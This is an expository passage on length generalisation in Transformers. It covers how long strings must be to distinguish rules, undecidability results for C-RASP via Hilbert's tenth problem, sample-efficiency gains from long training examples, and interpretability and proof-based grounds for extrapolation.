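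The definition requires agreement on every string, which is much stricter than requiring a good score on a random sample. Rules A and B already differ at length 80, but only on strings with more than 60 a's. Those make up about one in 730,000 random strings of that length, so a test of 10,000 random strings would probably miss them.

For some kinds of rule, N(c) is small. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one symbol at a time. Chen and colleagues show that strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to tell apart any two automata with at most c states. For 31 states, that is 60 symbols. If a tester knew that automata of this size could reproduce both the target and the network's behaviour, perfect agreement up to length 60 would guarantee agreement at length 200. Rule B is not a counterexample, because it needs 62 states. But there are more than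 2 × 10¹⁸ strings of up to 60 a's and b's, so nobody could test them all.

### When a program can compute the bound

To use N(c), a tester needs its value or an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a bound if and only if another program can decide whether any two descriptions define the same rule.

To see why, suppose a program computes the bound. We can then compare two descriptions by computing the bound for the larger one and trying both rules on every string up to that length. If they never disagree, they are the same rule. Conversely, suppose a program can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule. We can then list all the descriptions of size at most c, discard the pairs that define the same rule, and test each remaining pair on longer and longer strings until the two rules disagree. Each search must end because the rules differ, and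 N(c) is the length of the longest string needed for any pair.

For some kinds of grammar, no program can always decide whether two grammars describe the same language. This is true of context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets and much of the syntax of programming languages. N(c) still exists for every c, but no computable function gives an upper bound on it for all c.

### Equations hidden in counting programs

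Chen and colleagues found bounds for restricted C-RASP programs with one or two layers, and left the general case open. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that general C-RASP has no computable bound, even for programs with two layers, in which one count can depend on another. This is also true of the Transformers that compute the same rules. These Transformers round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

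The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no program can do this for every equation. Any such equation breaks down into equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z, and a string can represent a solution by how often each letter occurs.

For addition, the program checks that the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. Multiplication needs a special layout. The string for 3 · 2 = 6 is

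xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

At every y, the program checks that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's so far are equal. Every block therefore has three z's, and two blocks have six.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues join the strings for all the small equations and add a check that each variable has the same value throughout. The resulting program accepts some string if the original equation has a solution. Otherwise it rejects every string, just as a program that always answers no would. If a tester could calculate the string length up to which these two programs must be compared to tell whether they differ, the tester could also decide whether the equation has a solution, which is impossible. If the equation's smallest solution is in the billions, the program answers no on every string short enough to try.

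This doesn't contradict the bound that Chen and colleagues proved for two layers, because their restricted programs can't use fixed constants in certain comparisons, such as "at most 4 more a's than b's". Without these constants, the programs can't even check brackets nested to a limited depth.

If a Transformer also rounds inside attention, as it must on real hardware, a computable bound exists, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network, and no better bound is possible in the worst case. For example, a one-layer Transformer with p bits of precision can recognise whether a string has at least 2ᵖ a's. With 16 bits, the threshold is 65,536 a's, so on any shorter string the Transformer gives the same answer as a network that rejects every string.

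| Kind of rule | Measure of size | Length that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Number of states, c | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | Length of description | No computable bound |
| Restricted one-layer C-RASP | Largest constant, T | On the order of T² |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | T and the number of first-layer comparisons, K | T to a power proportional to K |
| C-RASP with two or more layers | Length of program | No computable bound |
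| Transformers with fixed precision throughout | Precision, width and number of layers | Exponential |

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why Transformers in experiments extrapolate only to limited lengths, for example from 50 symbols to 150 or from 40 to 500. This explanation seems doubtful for those experiments, because the programs in the proof encode hard equations, while many of the experimental tasks can be solved by programs of a few lines. A simpler explanation could be that attention spreads too thinly over long inputs, or that the random seed was unlucky.

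### Depth, difficulty and other orderings

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that measuring complexity differently doesn't avoid the problem. If no program can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule, no computable bound exists for any ordering of cases that a program can list, whether by length, nesting depth or difficulty.

A bound for one ordering of the cases doesn't carry over to another. Given any three different yes-or-no rules over infinitely many cases, at least two must give the same answer on each case, so some pair agrees on infinitely many cases. An ordering could put a million of those cases first, and a learner that had seen only those million couldn't tell the two rules apart. A proof that a network extrapolates in length therefore doesn't by itself establish whether it extrapolates in nesting depth.

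Accepting a small error rate helps if the tester knows what people will use the network for, though it doesn't remove the problem in general. If the network is right on every case up to some level, its error rate in use can't exceed the share of cases above that level. For example, if 99% of users' sums have at most 60 digits and the network gets all of those right, its error rate is at most 1%.

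*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* shows that for any list of different rules, some ordering of the cases separates the first m rules within m levels. Constructing this ordering requires knowing where the rules disagree, which no program can determine in general. But in practice a tester can often guess where a likely wrong rule would fail, for example on a sum with a long carry.

Zetzsche and colleagues study one-layer C-RASP programs and the type of C-RASP program that matches Transformers with fixed precision. They prove that if two such programs differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a, repeated a million times", and that the length of this description grows only polynomially with the size of the programs. A test at length 200 should therefore include repetitive strings, such as 200 a's, as well as random ones, although the theorem doesn't identify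 the string that separates a particular pair.

### A few long training examples

The bounds above assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. Henry and colleagues study learners that see only a random sample, and find that the length of the training strings can matter far more than their number.

In one task, a network must classify strings by whether they contain all 15 letters of an alphabet. If each letter is equally likely, a random string of 15 letters contains all of them about once in 335,000 draws, while a random string of 60 letters does so 78% of the time. The network would therefore see about 78 positive examples in a hundred 60-letter strings, but only about three in a million 15-letter strings.

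The general result has the same form. Let s be the number of letters, K the maximum training length and N the number of training strings. C is a threshold that depends on the network and the target. The bound on the error for longer strings is proportional to

1 / (N · a(K)), where a(K) = Pr[at least C successes in K trials, each with probability 1/s]

With s = 2 and C = 20, a(20) is about one in a million and a(40) is 56%. Going from 20 symbols to 40 improves the bound as much as multiplying the number of examples by 590,000. Further increases in length add little, because a(K) can't exceed 1.

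Henry and colleagues tested this by training ordinary Transformers on three families of tasks and scoring them at five times the training length. Longer strings could greatly reduce the number of examples needed. More complex targets required longer strings and more of them, while the size of the trained network made relatively little difference. The experiments support the pattern but not specific numbers, because the constants in the theory are too large to give realistic predictions. The researchers also kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so the results don't show how often training achieves a perfect fit.

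This helps developers who can label only a few long cases, but training on some 200-digit sums raises the cut-off to 200.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems are about exact identification in the worst case. They show that no general method can determine how far to test every two-layer program of a given size. They don't show that a particular network will fail at length 200, or rule out proving that two particular programs always agree. Most of them, like the guarantee for C-RASP, assume an idealised learner rather than ordinary training.

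*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) measures something closer to the typical case. It calculates what fraction of all possible weight settings, within set limits, makes a one-layer Transformer of fixed width give the right answer on every input of length n. As n grows, the fraction stays roughly constant for a task that depends on the first symbol. It shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n) for deciding which of two symbols is more common and to 1/n³ for a lookup task called INDEX, and it is zero for parity.

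If these rates held between lengths 60 and 200, the fraction would become about 4 times smaller for the majority task and 37 times smaller for INDEX. These figures aren't the probability that a trained network keeps working, because training doesn't pick weights at random. But they suggest that success up to length 60 is better evidence of success at longer lengths for some tasks than for others, and the ranking matches earlier experiments on which tasks are hard to extrapolate. The analysis also identified two sources of error in INDEX that grow with length. Zhu and Chiang then tried a design meant to remove one of them, which reached 85% accuracy at ten times the training length, compared with 60% for the original.

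### Grounds for projecting further

A proof about the network can justify a projection to any length. Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, give such proofs for restricted versions of several designs, including Transformers and recurrent networks. The simplest design applies one function φ to each input, adds up the results and applies a second function ρ:

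output = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₖ))

A network that applies a function φ to each input, adds the results and applies a function ρ to the total can compute a sum if φ and ρ leave numbers unchanged, or a product of positive numbers if φ is the logarithm and ρ is the exponential. Ahuja and Mansouri prove that if the target has the same restricted form as the network and the training data are varied enough, a network that minimises the expected error on short sequences is also right on longer ones. The proof assumes unlimited training data. It also assumes that the target has the right form, which no test score can establish.

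Knowledge of a network's internal mechanism is weaker than a proof but applies to more networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a trained Transformer as a program, then removes parts to find a small program that is sufficient. In small Transformers that extrapolated to longer inputs, the method often recovered a simple, readable program. A reader can work out what that program does at length 200, but this predicts the network's behaviour only if the two still match at that length. For example, describing the leaking counter as "counts the a's, then the b's" would have been nearly right but would have missed the failure at 73.

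A mechanism can be informative even if nobody knows exactly what it does. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on 270 small Transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore learn to check the numbers or the nesting. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on new strings of this kind, but they followed different rules on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

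Attention patterns on the ordinary strings helped to predict which rule a network would follow. In some networks, part of the attention mechanism distinguished places where too many brackets had closed from other places, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule. Yet when the researchers switched off these parts, they found that some had been making the network less likely to follow that rule, so the pattern was a useful sign but not the cause. The study shows that internal evidence can reveal which rule a network follows. It doesn't show how far the network can apply that rule, because the unfamiliar strings were no longer than the training strings.

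If people can check answers at the level where they will use the network, they don't need to project from its success at lower levels. A program can generate thousands of 200-digit sums to test the network on, and the formula for in-range tests then gives an upper bound on the error rate at that length, whatever the network's mechanism. Users can also check each answer as it arrives, by replaying the moves of a Tower of Hanoi solution or running a proof through Lean, so a wrong answer wastes time but doesn't mislead them. Neither check is possible for tasks that people cannot grade, so any projection has to rest on a proof or on knowledge of the mechanism.
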